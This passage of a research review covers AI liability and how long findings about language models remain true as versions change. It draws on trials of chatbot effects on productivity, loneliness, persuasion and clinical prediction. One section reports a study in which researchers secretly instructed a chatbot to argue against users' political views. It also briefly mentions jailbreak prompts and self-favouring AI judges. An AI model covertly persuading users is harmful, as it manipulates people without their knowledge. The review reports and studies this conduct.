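Critics object that without proof of causation, a company may have to pay for harm it didn't cause. The randomised trial described at the start, in which 600 borrowers with the assistant and 500 without it defaulted, shows how large the error could be. If the assistant didn't save anyone from default, it caused 100 of the 600. Any one of those 600 therefore has a 100/600, or 17%, chance of being among them. In general, if users suffer harm at *r* times the rate of similar non-users, the chance that the system caused a particular user's harm is

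(*r* − 1)/*r*

This probability exceeds one half only when *r* is above 2. Here *r* is 1.2, so under the usual civil standard of "more likely than not", all 600 claimants would lose and the bank would pay nothing for the 100 defaults it caused. If the court instead presumed that the bank caused all 600 defaults, the bank would pay for six times the harm it caused. It might then withdraw an assistant that helps most customers.

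Proportional liability would get the total right. The bank would pay a sixth of each borrower's loss, which adds up to 100 losses. The 100 people whom the assistant harmed would get too little, and the other 500 would get money for losses they would have had anyway. This is unfair, but the bank would have the right incentive to find a safer assistant.

Liability could also deter companies from improving their systems, since each update might introduce a defect. The European rules reduce this problem by also making manufacturers liable for failing to provide safety updates, so a company can't avoid liability by leaving a dangerous version alone. The rules do less to encourage updates to a system that is already safe, because the company takes on the risk of a new defect while customers may get most of the benefit.

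A company can also end up paying for another company's mistake. If a bank's instructions caused a sound model to give bad advice, the developer shouldn't pay. In Europe, the injured person can recover from any company that is liable, and the companies can then dispute their shares between themselves, which spares the injured person a technical argument. But a developer whose model was sound isn't liable, and it will want the bank's instructions and logs to prove that the model was sound.

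To apply proportional liability, a court also needs a value for *r*, and the bank may have run its trial on only one version. If the trial tested the March version and the borrower took advice from the June version, the court has to decide whether the assistant still had about the same effect in June.

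## How long findings about a model stay true of its successors

A trial of the March version helps a court judge the June version only if findings about one version hold for the next. Researchers have begun to measure how long findings last, mostly by repeating old tests on newer models.

### Fifty published findings, tested again

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models. They used 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding they fitted a trend line relating the effect to the models' release dates, and took its value at 30 September 2026. The *relative effect size* is

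*e* = effect in current models / effect in the original paper

When *e* is 1, the effect is as strong as it was in the paper, and when *e* is 0, the effect is gone. Queen and Zou call a finding expired when *e* is 0.2 or less. For example, researchers reported in 2023 that 55% of the citations in ChatGPT's short literature reviews were fake. If the effect is that percentage, the finding expires when the trend line falls to 11%. Recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invent citations, though some others still invent them.

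| Verdict | Findings | What they concern |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Mostly failures of ability, such as miscounting letters, missing facts in the middle of long texts and inventing citations |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Social biases, invented names of software packages, and prompts that get around a model's safeguards |
| Persisted | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgement |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Models favouring their own answers when they act as judges, praise that follows the user's preference, and uneven "random" numbers |

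Older models often abandoned a correct answer when a user challenged it, but this finding no longer holds for newer models. However, newer models adjust their praise to the user's preference more than the models in the original study did. A company that retested only the first finding would conclude that newer models flatter people less.

In the study, 56% of the findings have not expired, so Turner (2026) goes too far in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a blog post that sums up the study as showing that most claims don't hold up a few months after publication. Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news report, gives the average life of an effect as about 16 months, but this average appears to cover only the findings that have already expired. Leaving out the other 28 makes findings look shorter-lived than they are. The shortest-lived effect,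 a tendency to reason too long about simple arithmetic, lasted six weeks.

Widely cited weaknesses may be unusually short-lived, because developers read about them and have a reason to fix them. If a bank's chatbot explains late fees badly, that fault may be unknown outside the bank, so it could survive many upgrades. Retesting newer models for old faults can't reveal faults that only the newer models have.

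An expired finding can still matter to customers. If a bank's chatbot used to mislead half of them about fees and now misleads one in ten, the effect has fallen to a fifth of its old size and counts as expired. The trend line can also hide differences between models, and Queen and Zou point out that an expired effect may still be strong in some models. The bank therefore has to test the model it uses.

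### How old the evidence is when it appears

By the time a study comes out, the models it tested often have successors. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) examined 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model tested in each study had been available for a median of 281 days when the study appeared. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints, which researchers post without waiting for peer review. In 35 of the 40 studies, at least one tested model family already had a newer member.

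Only seven studies identified a model exactly enough to establish which version was tested, and only three clearly repeated any of their tests on a successor. Without an exact identifier, researchers can't run the old and new versions side by side to check whether a different result comes from a change in the model or in the test.

Iacono chose the 40 studies to cover many subjects and types of publication, and coded them alone, so the counts can't show how common the problem is elsewhere. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, looked at 1,845 publications that compared language models. Of those published in 2026 whose newest model had an identifiable successor, 97% came out after that successor. The share among all publications is probably lower, because this figure leaves out those whose newest model had no identified successor.

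Faster peer review would not help much, because 80.6% of the journal articles that a newer model had overtaken by publication had already been overtaken when the journal received them. The lag may also matter more each year, since Trišović (2026) finds in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* that models' useful life in research shortens by 23% with each release year.

The release of a newer model doesn't make an older finding false. Iacono separates *model age*, the time since the tested model's release, from *claim currency*, the extent to which a conclusion still has support after the models change. The release date is enough to calculate model age, but judging claim currency requires either another test or a good reason to think the change doesn't matter.

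### A stable average can hide large changes

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) suggests that a new model can behave differently from its predecessor even when the two get nearly the same score on a test. A bank that repeats an old test on its new chatbot could therefore wrongly conclude that the chatbot behaves as before. The study put 2,000 multiple-choice questions to two pairs of small models, asking each question ten times because a model's answer can vary. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 38.6% between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and from 44.9% to 47.7% between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3.

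To see which questions had changed, Cacioli adapted the Reliable Change Index, which clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient has improved by more than measurement error:

index = (new share correct − old share correct) / standard error of the difference

A change is reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96. For Llama, the standard error was 0.085, so the share of correct answers had to rise or fall by more than 0.167, which means by at least two answers out of ten.

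By this test, Llama's performance changed on 21.3% of the questions, improving on 11.0% and getting worse on 10.3%. Qwen's changed on 28.0%, improving on 15.3% and getting worse on 12.7%. The averages hardly changed because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and Qwen 3 at law, while both improved in the other three subjects tested.

The Llama figures are somewhat uncertain because another breakdown in the paper lists 591 changed questions (30%) instead of 426. Cacioli also randomly swapped the old and new labels and found that chance could produce as many deteriorations as Qwen had. But swapping labels turns gains into losses without changing their size, so this test can show whether losses outnumber gains, but not whether the answers really changed. Half of Qwen's reliably changed questions moved by at least nine answers out of ten, which is far too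 much for random variation.

These models have only seven or eight billion parameters, and larger ones may be more consistent. Some losses were inevitable, since accuracy on a question that a model always gets right can only fall. The result still supports comparing old and new versions customer by customer, as the methods for reusing old trials do. A bank's new chatbot could give advice as good as the old one's on average, but worse advice to customers already in debt.

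Repeating a test with the old prompt can also make a model seem to have lost an ability it still has. In a widely discussed test, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied that they saw no evidence of lost ability. The model had started to respond differently to some prompts, and slightly different wording was enough to bring the ability out. This difference matters to a researcher who wants to know what a model can do, but a business that had kept its old prompt would still have got worse answers.

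### A bias that kept its direction and changed in size

Some findings stay broadly true of later models, though the numbers change. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked models from five companies whether to invest in a start-up and how much. Within each comparison, the pitches differed only in the founder's name and university. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025 and twice more in the autumn of 2026, for a total of 248,400 requests.

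Founders from elite universities received more money in all 16 runs. Within the year, the providers had retired two of the four models from the first audit and withdrawn another from the service that Facchini used. The fourth was still available under the same name, and its bias was about four fifths of its original size. The successors of the other models also favoured founders from elite universities, but by different amounts. For one successor, the bias affected whether it invested at all rather than how much.

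Facchini proposes that some biases are common to a whole class of models, for instance because developers train them on similar data, while the measured size of a bias applies only to one model at one time. This would explain why the bias persisted when the model changed, but the audit covers only one decision and a few families of models, and it did not test where the bias came from.

Knowing the direction of an effect can be enough to justify a warning. New York City requires employers that use AI hiring tools to have them independently audited for bias, and accepts each audit for up to a year. If an audit finds that a tool prefers candidates from elite universities, that finding may still hold at the end of the year, even if the estimate of the preference's size is out of date.

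Compensation depends on the size of the effect. In the bank's trial, users defaulted at 1.2 times the normal rate, so there was a 17% chance that the assistant had caused any one user's default. If the June version raised defaults by only four fifths as much, its users would default at 1.16 times the normal rate, and the chance would be 14% (0.16/1.16). If the effect had fallen to a fifth, the chance would be 4%. A court using proportional liability could tolerate the error from applying the trial's 17% to the June version in the first case, but not in the second.

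### METR's trials with software developers

The evidence so far concerns what models write, but METR measured how AI affects people's work. Newer tools made its result out of date within about a year. In the first half of 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks from their own projects. It randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers had expected AI to save them time.

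METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI now reduced task time by 18% for the original developers (with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). A task that took the original developers 100 minutes without AI would have taken them about 119 minutes with it in the first trial and 82 in the second.

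Both intervals from the second trial include zero effect, so that trial alone doesn't establish that AI saved time. The change between the trials is more convincing. For the original developers, it is about 2.3 standard errors, assuming the two estimates are independent, which is only roughly true.

METR trusts the second trial less than the first. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain that more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably deterred others. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR they had left out some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. These were probably the tasks on which AI saved the most time, so the true saving was probably larger than the estimate.

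The first trial may have been right about the tools of early 2025, but it was a poor guide to the tools people were using a year later. Newer models were one reason. Developers had also begun to use agents that carry out whole tasks, some ran several at once, and the second trial covered different projects. The two trials aren't enough to determine how much each of these changes contributed.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that better isolates the model's effect. Participants all had eight hours to make the same program run faster, and METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot covers a single programming task, but it shows that switching between models released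 about four months apart can greatly change how much people get done.

### Whether effects on people last longer

One argument for relying on older evidence is that people and institutions change more slowly than software, so findings about them should stay true for longer. Iacono similarly proposes that claims about what a model can do, or how it ranks, would need checking after every major release, while findings about trust, learning or how an organisation works would often stay informative for longer, unless they depend on a particular ability or product design. Iacono offers this as a guide to what needs retesting and has not validated it.

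One argument for the proposal is that a new version changes what people read but not how they respond to it. The bank already assumes this when it pools defaults by recommendation. Research on political persuasion gives the assumption some support. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a project that tested 19 models on over 700 political issues and found that messages were more persuasive when they contained more factual claims. If people respond to factual claims the same way whichever model writes them, researchers could estimate how persuasive a new model is by counting the claims in its messages. But a pattern across 19 models doesn't show that people will respond the same way in two years.

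A study of health advice also found an effect in the same direction with three models. Reiter (2026) reports in *comparing performance of llms is not very interesting* that people using GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 42% to 54% of cases, those using Llama 3 in 39% to 50%, and those using Command R+ in 34% to 40%. People without a chatbot, who could use a search engine, did so in 55% to 67%. Since all three chatbot groups did worse, the cause is unlikely to be a fault in one model. Reiter accepts that newer models may do better but wants experiments to show it, and experiments would also be needed to show that newer models still do worse.

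METR's experience suggests that people's responses to AI change over time. Within about a year, some developers went from accepting a ban on AI for half their tasks to refusing to work under one. People who rely on a tool that much may also check its work less, so a new version could affect them differently even if it wrote the same code as its predecessor.

Effects on whole organisations may change more slowly than effects on single tasks. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports that developers with AI tools write much more code than those without, but don't release proportionately more new software. If something other than coding speed limits releases, a model that writes code twice as fast may hardly affect them. However, the comparison is between people with and without AI, so it doesn't show what happens when a company moves from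 one version to the next.

None of these studies compared several versions of a model on an outcome that takes a year to appear. It is plausible that findings about such outcomes stay true of later versions, but this is untested, and METR's trials are a reason not to assume it.

Evaluators can check the part of an effect that depends on the model with less work. Iacono suggests choosing, in advance, a small set of cases most likely to overturn a finding and running them on each successor. The bank could save 200 opening questions from customers whose circumstances made a five-year loan risky. If the old chatbot recommended that loan in 120 cases and the new one does so in 115, the old finding about defaults is still relevant. If the new one does so in only ten, the loan may be just as risky, but the chatbot will recommend it to far fewer customers. The bank could not learn from either result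 whether customers now follow the chatbot's advice more readily than they did in March.

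## What multi-week studies of people can say about lasting effects

Researchers have to follow people who use a chatbot to find out how they respond to it. A version that stays in use for two months leaves time for a trial of several weeks, and predicting late outcomes from early signals works only if those weeks are informative. Most trials so far have measured loneliness, opinions or wellbeing. Researchers can ask about these at any time, unlike a loan default, so they can check whether an effect from the first days lasts.

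### Why heavy users feel worse

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 981 people to different ways of using ChatGPT for four weeks. Some typed and others spoke, and they were assigned personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. In an October 2025 update, the researchers reported no significant effects of these assignments on outcomes such as loneliness. However, participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

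The second finding doesn't show that heavy use did harm, because the participants chose how much to use the chatbot. Suppose some participants go through a breakup during the month. They talk to the chatbot for 20 minutes a day instead of five, and the breakup makes them a point lonelier on the study's scale. Even if the chatbot affects nobody, the heavy users will end the month a point lonelier than the rest. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start wouldn't remove this difference, because the breakups happened later.

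A much longer study has the same weakness. Folk and Dunn, in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, people who turned to chatbots more for company felt more emotionally isolated four months later, and people who felt isolated later used chatbots more. Knowing which change came first helps in judging cause, but an earlier event, such as a breakup, could have caused both. Chatbot use also did not predict a significant fall in a broader measure of social connection. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analysis was exploratory.

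A better test is to randomise how much people use AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, about half for 14 days and the rest for one day. Software blocked more than 30 assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to the 46th. That group also met more people in person. Some participants said they asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked a chatbot.

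This is evidence that using AI makes some people slightly lonelier, even though 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. The evidence is weaker than a placebo-controlled drug trial would provide, because participants knew what they had given up and may have expected to feel better. It also doesn't support the simplest reading of the association Fang and colleagues found, which is that more minutes a day cause more loneliness. If that were so, the heaviest users should have gained most from stopping, but Zhao and colleagues found no such pattern.

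### One point after eight weeks, 21 after one conversation

For the study *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they secretly instructed one group's chatbot to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants kept an unmodified chatbot, and some had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

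Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Covert persuasion had few opportunities, and four in ten people in that group never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added an economics news story and suggested questions to create more. Limited exposure doesn't fully explain the small effect, because the estimated effect on people who did encounter the argument was still only 0.068 standard deviations.

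The timing of the measurements also favours the open conversation. The researchers measured its effect within minutes, while a covert argument might have been weeks old by the final survey. The covert effect was 0.099 among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the last 24 hours, and 0.059 among those with an opening in the last seven days. Velez and colleagues don't treat these estimates as causal, because the groups depend on what people did during the study, but the estimates are what one would expect if much of the persuasion wore off within days.

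Weekly surveys showed no sign that the covert effect was accumulating. However, only a third of the group encountered the argument in the first five weeks, so for most of the trial, most people had no effect that could accumulate.

The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. Cancelling was reasonable if covert effects only fade, but it means nobody knows how much of the 21-point shift remained after four weeks.

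### Effects measured twice

In the UK AI Security Institute's study *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 UK residents talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 60% of the control group. Wellbeing was slightly lower in the problem group than in the control group right after the conversation, but not at the follow-up.

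Three other experiments allow a comparison over time. Before their main trial, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave a balanced account. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested whether reflecting with a chatbot made 400 people more willing to admit they might be wrong. Zhao and colleagues surveyed their participants again after they had gone back to using AI.

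| What people did | Outcome | First effect | Later effect | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussed a problem instead of a hobby | Wellbeing score | −0.09 | −0.02 | 2–3 weeks |
| Discussed social media with a chatbot that praised it | Opinion of social media (standard deviations) | 0.17 | 0.10 | 3 weeks |
| Reflected on their beliefs with a chatbot | Intellectual humility (scale points) | 0.19 | 0.19 | 2 weeks |
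| Gave up AI for 14 days | Loneliness (standard deviations) | −0.10 | −0.16 | 2 weeks |

One effect disappeared, one shrank, one stayed the same and one grew, so there is no general rule for predicting a late effect from an early one. The growth in the last row may be chance, since the change is only about one standard error. Uneven dropout could also bias that result, because 76% of the 14-day group were still answering at the later measurement, compared with 66% of the one-day group. The 14-day group also reported still using AI less, so the later figure may reflect a new habit as well as the original 14 days.

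Even when an effect clearly shrinks, two measurements don't determine what happens next. The change in opinion about social media shrank by 40% in three weeks. If it keeps shrinking by 40% every three weeks, almost nothing will remain after a year, but if it levels off, it could still be 0.10.

An effect can also shrink because the comparison group catches up. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), people had one session with a chatbot, and a month later their distress had fallen by 2.6 points more than a control group's. The difference had been larger after a week, although the decrease was not statistically significant. The control group was recovering too, as most people do after a breakup.

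A chatbot can improve people's mood in the short term without making them less lonely later. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which students had a less negative mood after talking to a chatbot than after writing in a journal. On day 15 they were no less lonely, while students who had texted another student were. A company that judged its chatbot by mood after each session would have wrongly expected it to reduce loneliness.

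The largest gap in this evidence is how people's decisions turned out. Luettgau and colleagues found that more than 60% of participants followed even high-stakes advice. If someone left a job because of the conversation, their mood may have recovered within three weeks, but that was far too soon to tell whether leaving was a mistake.

### Growth while people keep using a system

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. The chatbot remembered earlier conversations in one group, had the user's answers to a questionnaire in another, and had no personal information in the third. In all three groups, people felt about 0.19 standard deviations closer to the chatbot with each session and reported that their conversations were 0.12 standard deviations more intimate. Personalisation made no detectable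 difference to either trend.

There was no group without AI, so part of the rise may come from spending five days thinking about relationships, or from answering the same questions every evening. The rise must also slow down within weeks, because at 0.19 standard deviations a day, closeness would increase by more than ten standard deviations in eight weeks, which no questionnaire could record. Akbulut and colleagues stopped measuring on day five, so their study can't show when it slows.

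Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that safety assessments neglect harms that build up over many acceptable conversations. These harms are harder to notice because no single event draws attention to them, and because people's own circumstances affect both how they use an assistant and how they feel. Researchers also have to decide which outcome to track, for how long, and what to compare it with.

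Li and colleagues add that averages can hide harm to some people. In earlier research on adolescents, social media use was associated with better wellbeing for some and worse wellbeing for others. If an assistant made one user in ten lonelier by 0.5 standard deviations and the other nine less lonely by 0.05, average loneliness would rise by only 0.005.

Li and colleagues present social media as a guide to what to investigate, but offer no measurements showing that AI has the same effects. The closest evidence here that effects accumulate is that Zhao and colleagues' participants benefited more from giving up AI if they had held a ChatGPT account for longer. This could mean that harm builds up over years, or that early adopters differ from later ones, since sign-up dates were not randomised.

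### What a null result excludes

A finding of no significant effect excludes only effects large enough for the study to detect. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) compared 21 days of talking to a companion chatbot with 21 days of word games among 183 participants and found no significant overall effect on social health. With two equal groups and a single final measurement, a trial of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.41 standard deviations. It would usually miss an effect of 0.10 standard deviations, because an 80% chance of detecting one that small requires nearly 1,600 people in each group.

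In Velez and colleagues' trial, the 95% confidence interval for covert persuasion runs from −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points, so an average shift of ten points at eight weeks is very unlikely. The trial tested only brief hints on one topic, and a company that argued more openly might have a larger effect.

The result is also compatible with a harm that becomes important later. Suppose an effect grows steadily and reaches 0.20 standard deviations after a year. At eight weeks it would be 0.20 × 8/52, or 0.031 standard deviations. The trial's standard error was 0.018, even with more than 2,500 people answering the final survey, so the effect would be only 1.7 standard errors from zero.

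Harm to a minority is even harder to rule out. In Luettgau and colleagues' study, between 6% and 8% of people in each group had crossed a clinical threshold for depression or anxiety by the follow-up, and the groups did not detectably differ. If the nine groups were equal in size, the control group had about 256 people. A rate of 7% in the control group and 10% in the other eight would then have differed by less than two standard errors, so the advice could have pushed 30 in every 1,000 people over the threshold without the study detecting it.

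Some outcomes take so long to appear that a short study is guaranteed to find no effect on them. Since a default takes at least 90 days, an eight-week trial of loan advice would record none in either group, however bad the advice was. Before relying on a null result, the bank should check whether the harm could have appeared before the study ended.

### Following people for longer

In *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a paper led by Google researchers, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues ask their field for measures of how people's behaviour changes as they use a model, datasets that follow conversations over long periods, and training methods that use both to reduce harm. They want to estimate states such as loneliness from what people write, as well as from questionnaires. Trials with scheduled sessions lose participants, and people may behave differently when they know researchers are reading.

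Programs that score users' conversations with an assistant could cover far more users for far longer than a trial. Mitchell and colleagues warn that a program that scores text may not measure what its designers intend, so someone still has to check the scores against real outcomes. There are also no conversations to score after a person stops using the assistant, which may be when the harm is greatest.

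Only one of the randomised studies here followed people for more than a month after they stopped using the chatbot. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), researchers gave some patients access to a health chatbot until after their visit to the doctor, then tracked all the patients' care three to six months after the experiment. Patients given access made as many later visits as the others, but the chatbot's effect on their diagnostic testing persisted.

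This design, like a holdback for one-off loan advice, doesn't require the old version to stay in service. Studying months of use with one fixed version is much harder. Velez and colleagues kept the same two models and the same hidden instruction for eight weeks but changed the service around them in the sixth and seventh weeks. Folk and Dunn's participants spent a year using whatever models their chatbots ran on. Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of giving up every assistant at once.

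People don't stop using AI after a study exposes them to it once. *Directional AI Advice* could not determine whether one conversation had permanently changed what patients asked their doctors for, or whether the patients had gone on to consult other AI tools.

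## When the effects of several versions mix

Someone who uses an assistant for a year will probably use several versions of it. If that person then defaults on a loan, the bank may want to divide the blame among the versions, but there may be no single correct way to do so.

The effects of different versions can mix in three ways. A person may use several versions before the outcome appears, like the borrower who asked about the loan in March, a late payment in June and refinancing in October. An early version may leave a habit or belief that persists while the person uses a later one, which researchers call *carry-over*. A developer may train a later version on an earlier one's outputs, or on records of what happened to the people it advised, so a fault can reach customers who never used the version in which it began.

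### Dividing six defaults between two versions

Suppose the March version recommends five-year loans, and the June version tells customers that skipping a payment does little harm. For every 100 borrowers, the March version alone would add 2 defaults and the June version alone would add 1. Together they add 6, because people who skip payments on a long loan have more time to fall behind.

If the bank counts the March version first, it attributes 2 of the 6 defaults to the March version and 4 to the June version. If it counts the June version first, it attributes 5 to the March version and 1 to the June version.

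| Version counted first | March version's share | June version's share |
|---|---|---|
| March | 2 | 4 |
| June | 5 | 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 3.5 | 2.5 |

The average over all possible orders is the *Shapley value*. It is the only rule that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, a version that never changes the harm gets nothing, two interchangeable versions get equal shares, and a version's share of two harms combined is the sum of its shares of each.

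These conditions make it a reasonable way to split a bill, but 3.5 does not measure how many defaults the March version caused. Withdrawing the March version would have prevented 5 defaults, and withdrawing the June version would have prevented 4. The total of 9 counts 3 defaults twice, because they needed both versions and withdrawing either one would have prevented them. A bank deciding whether to withdraw one version needs the figure for that version, not the average.

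The shares also depend on what counts as a version. Suppose the bank had released the June advice in two stages, neither of which had any effect without the other. Counting each stage as a version would reduce the March version's share from 3.5 to 3, even though the borrowers received the same advice. A company could therefore change the shares by changing how it numbers its releases.

If the two versions together had added only 3 defaults, the March version would account for 2 and the June version for 1 in either order. The bank can test whether effects add up like this by randomly assigning borrowers to neither version, only the March version, only the June version, or both. If 5% default with neither, the bank needs about 2,300 borrowers in each of the four groups to detect the 3 extra defaults per 100. Testing every combination of six versions would require 64 groups. Measuring the total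 effect takes only one comparison group without the assistant, and the total is enough for a rule that holds the bank responsible for the whole sequence of versions.

### Habits that outlast the version

Vicente and Matute (2023) measured carry-over directly in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*. Participants diagnosed a fictitious disease by judging whether tissue samples contained more dark or more light cells. A simulated AI gave mostly correct advice but was always wrong about samples with 40% dark and 60% light cells.

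In one experiment, people using the AI misclassified 35% of those samples, while people working alone misclassified 6%. After the researchers switched the AI off, the rates were 18% and 5%, so nearly half of the difference remained. People who had used the AI were also more likely to extend its error to evenly mixed samples, which it had never advised them on.

The researchers measured this within a single session, so the experiment doesn't show whether such habits last for months. The amount of carry-over also varies. In a follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), the error rate fell from 29% to 19% once the AI was off. Among people told beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, it fell from 13% to 7%. The groups did not differ significantly after the AI was off.

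If the bank's customers carry over habits in this way, a good version that follows a bad one will look worse than it is, because some of its customers will still be making mistakes they learned from the bad one.

### When a correct warning looks like a false alarm

A model can also affect its successors by changing the records they learn from. Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 patients, each with a 40% risk of dying. Doctors treat them more intensively, which halves the risk, so 20 die instead of 40. The model's predictions will then look too high when compared with the records. If the developer trains the next version on those records, it will predict a 20% risk for patients with the same symptoms. A hospital that flags only patients above 30% will then stop flagging these patients, and if doctors return to ordinary care, 40 of the next 100 will die.

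In 2023, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated this problem in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, with data from 130,000 critical care admissions in New York and Boston. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* reports that a model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining on records that its own predictions had affected. In another simulation, developers built a model to predict death after the hospital had used one that predicted kidney injury, and the new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. When the hospital used both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

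These figures depend on how the researchers simulated doctors' responses, but the situation they describe is common. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* discusses it for the fourth version of SPARRA, Scotland's score for predicting emergency admissions. Family doctors could already see the third version's scores and might have acted on them. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* reports that Vaid and colleagues want hospitals to keep track of every patient whose care a prediction influenced.

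Retraining works well when predictions haven't affected the records. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* simulated five years of use with real hospital data. It measured the chance that the model gave a higher score to a child the hospital admitted than to one it didn't. Without retraining, this fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, but with weekly retraining it fell only from 0.851 to 0.838. Predictions in a simulation based on past records can't change whom the hospital admitted, so they couldn't distort the records used for retraining.

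Accuracy after release is a poor guide to whether a model helped. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cancer centre that reserves radiotherapy for patients whom a model expects to live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. Those tumours respond best to radiotherapy, so the patients die even sooner than before, and the model becomes better at telling the two groups apart. The paper also proves, for a simple setting, that if a model's predicted risks match the actual risks both before and after doctors start using it, the model has changed nothing.

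### Monitoring a model that changes its own results

*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicts whether a patient will unexpectedly return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors can respond by booking an early follow-up visit. To judge the model fairly, the hospital has to estimate how accurate the predictions would be if every patient received the same treatment.

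A hospital can randomise follow-up visits with known probabilities and weight the results accordingly, much as in off-policy evaluation. Suppose one in ten flagged patients, chosen at random, gets no follow-up. If 40% of those patients return to hospital, the model was right about the risk, even if only 20% of the patients with follow-up return. Without randomising, the hospital can estimate the probabilities from complete records of what influenced the doctors' choices. But every kind of patient must sometimes get follow-up and sometimes not, which becomes less likely as doctors come to trust an accurate model.

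Feng and colleagues' procedures add up the evidence of error since each possible starting date and raise an alarm when the largest sum passes a limit. In their simulations, patients' risks changed suddenly after the first 500 patients. Monitoring that ignored the doctors' responses raised the alarm fastest when the change affected everyone, but could be among the slowest when it affected only some patients. The best method that allowed for the doctors' responses checked whether predicted risks were more extreme than actual risks in any group of patients. Randomising follow-up sometimes delayed detection, because it left fewer patients on the treatment whose results had changed.

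### Training on text that earlier versions wrote

Language models also learn from text that earlier models produced. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that training on such text indiscriminately makes rare parts of the original data disappear, which they called *model collapse*. Suppose one in 1,000 of the documents a model generates concerns an unusual kind of debt. A random sample of 1,000 of these documents has a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of containing none about it. A model that learns only from a sample with none can't pass the subject on to its successors.

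Whether collapse occurs depends mainly on what else is in the training data. Earlier research found that models can deteriorate without limit if each generation's output replaces the old data, but that the damage stays bounded if developers keep the old data and add to it. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, worked out an exact condition for a simplified case. Each generation estimates the average and spread of a bell-shaped distribution from all the data so far, without knowing which data are real. The estimates converge on the truth if, and only if, this sum over all generations is infinite:

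Σ (1 − α) × *n*/*N*

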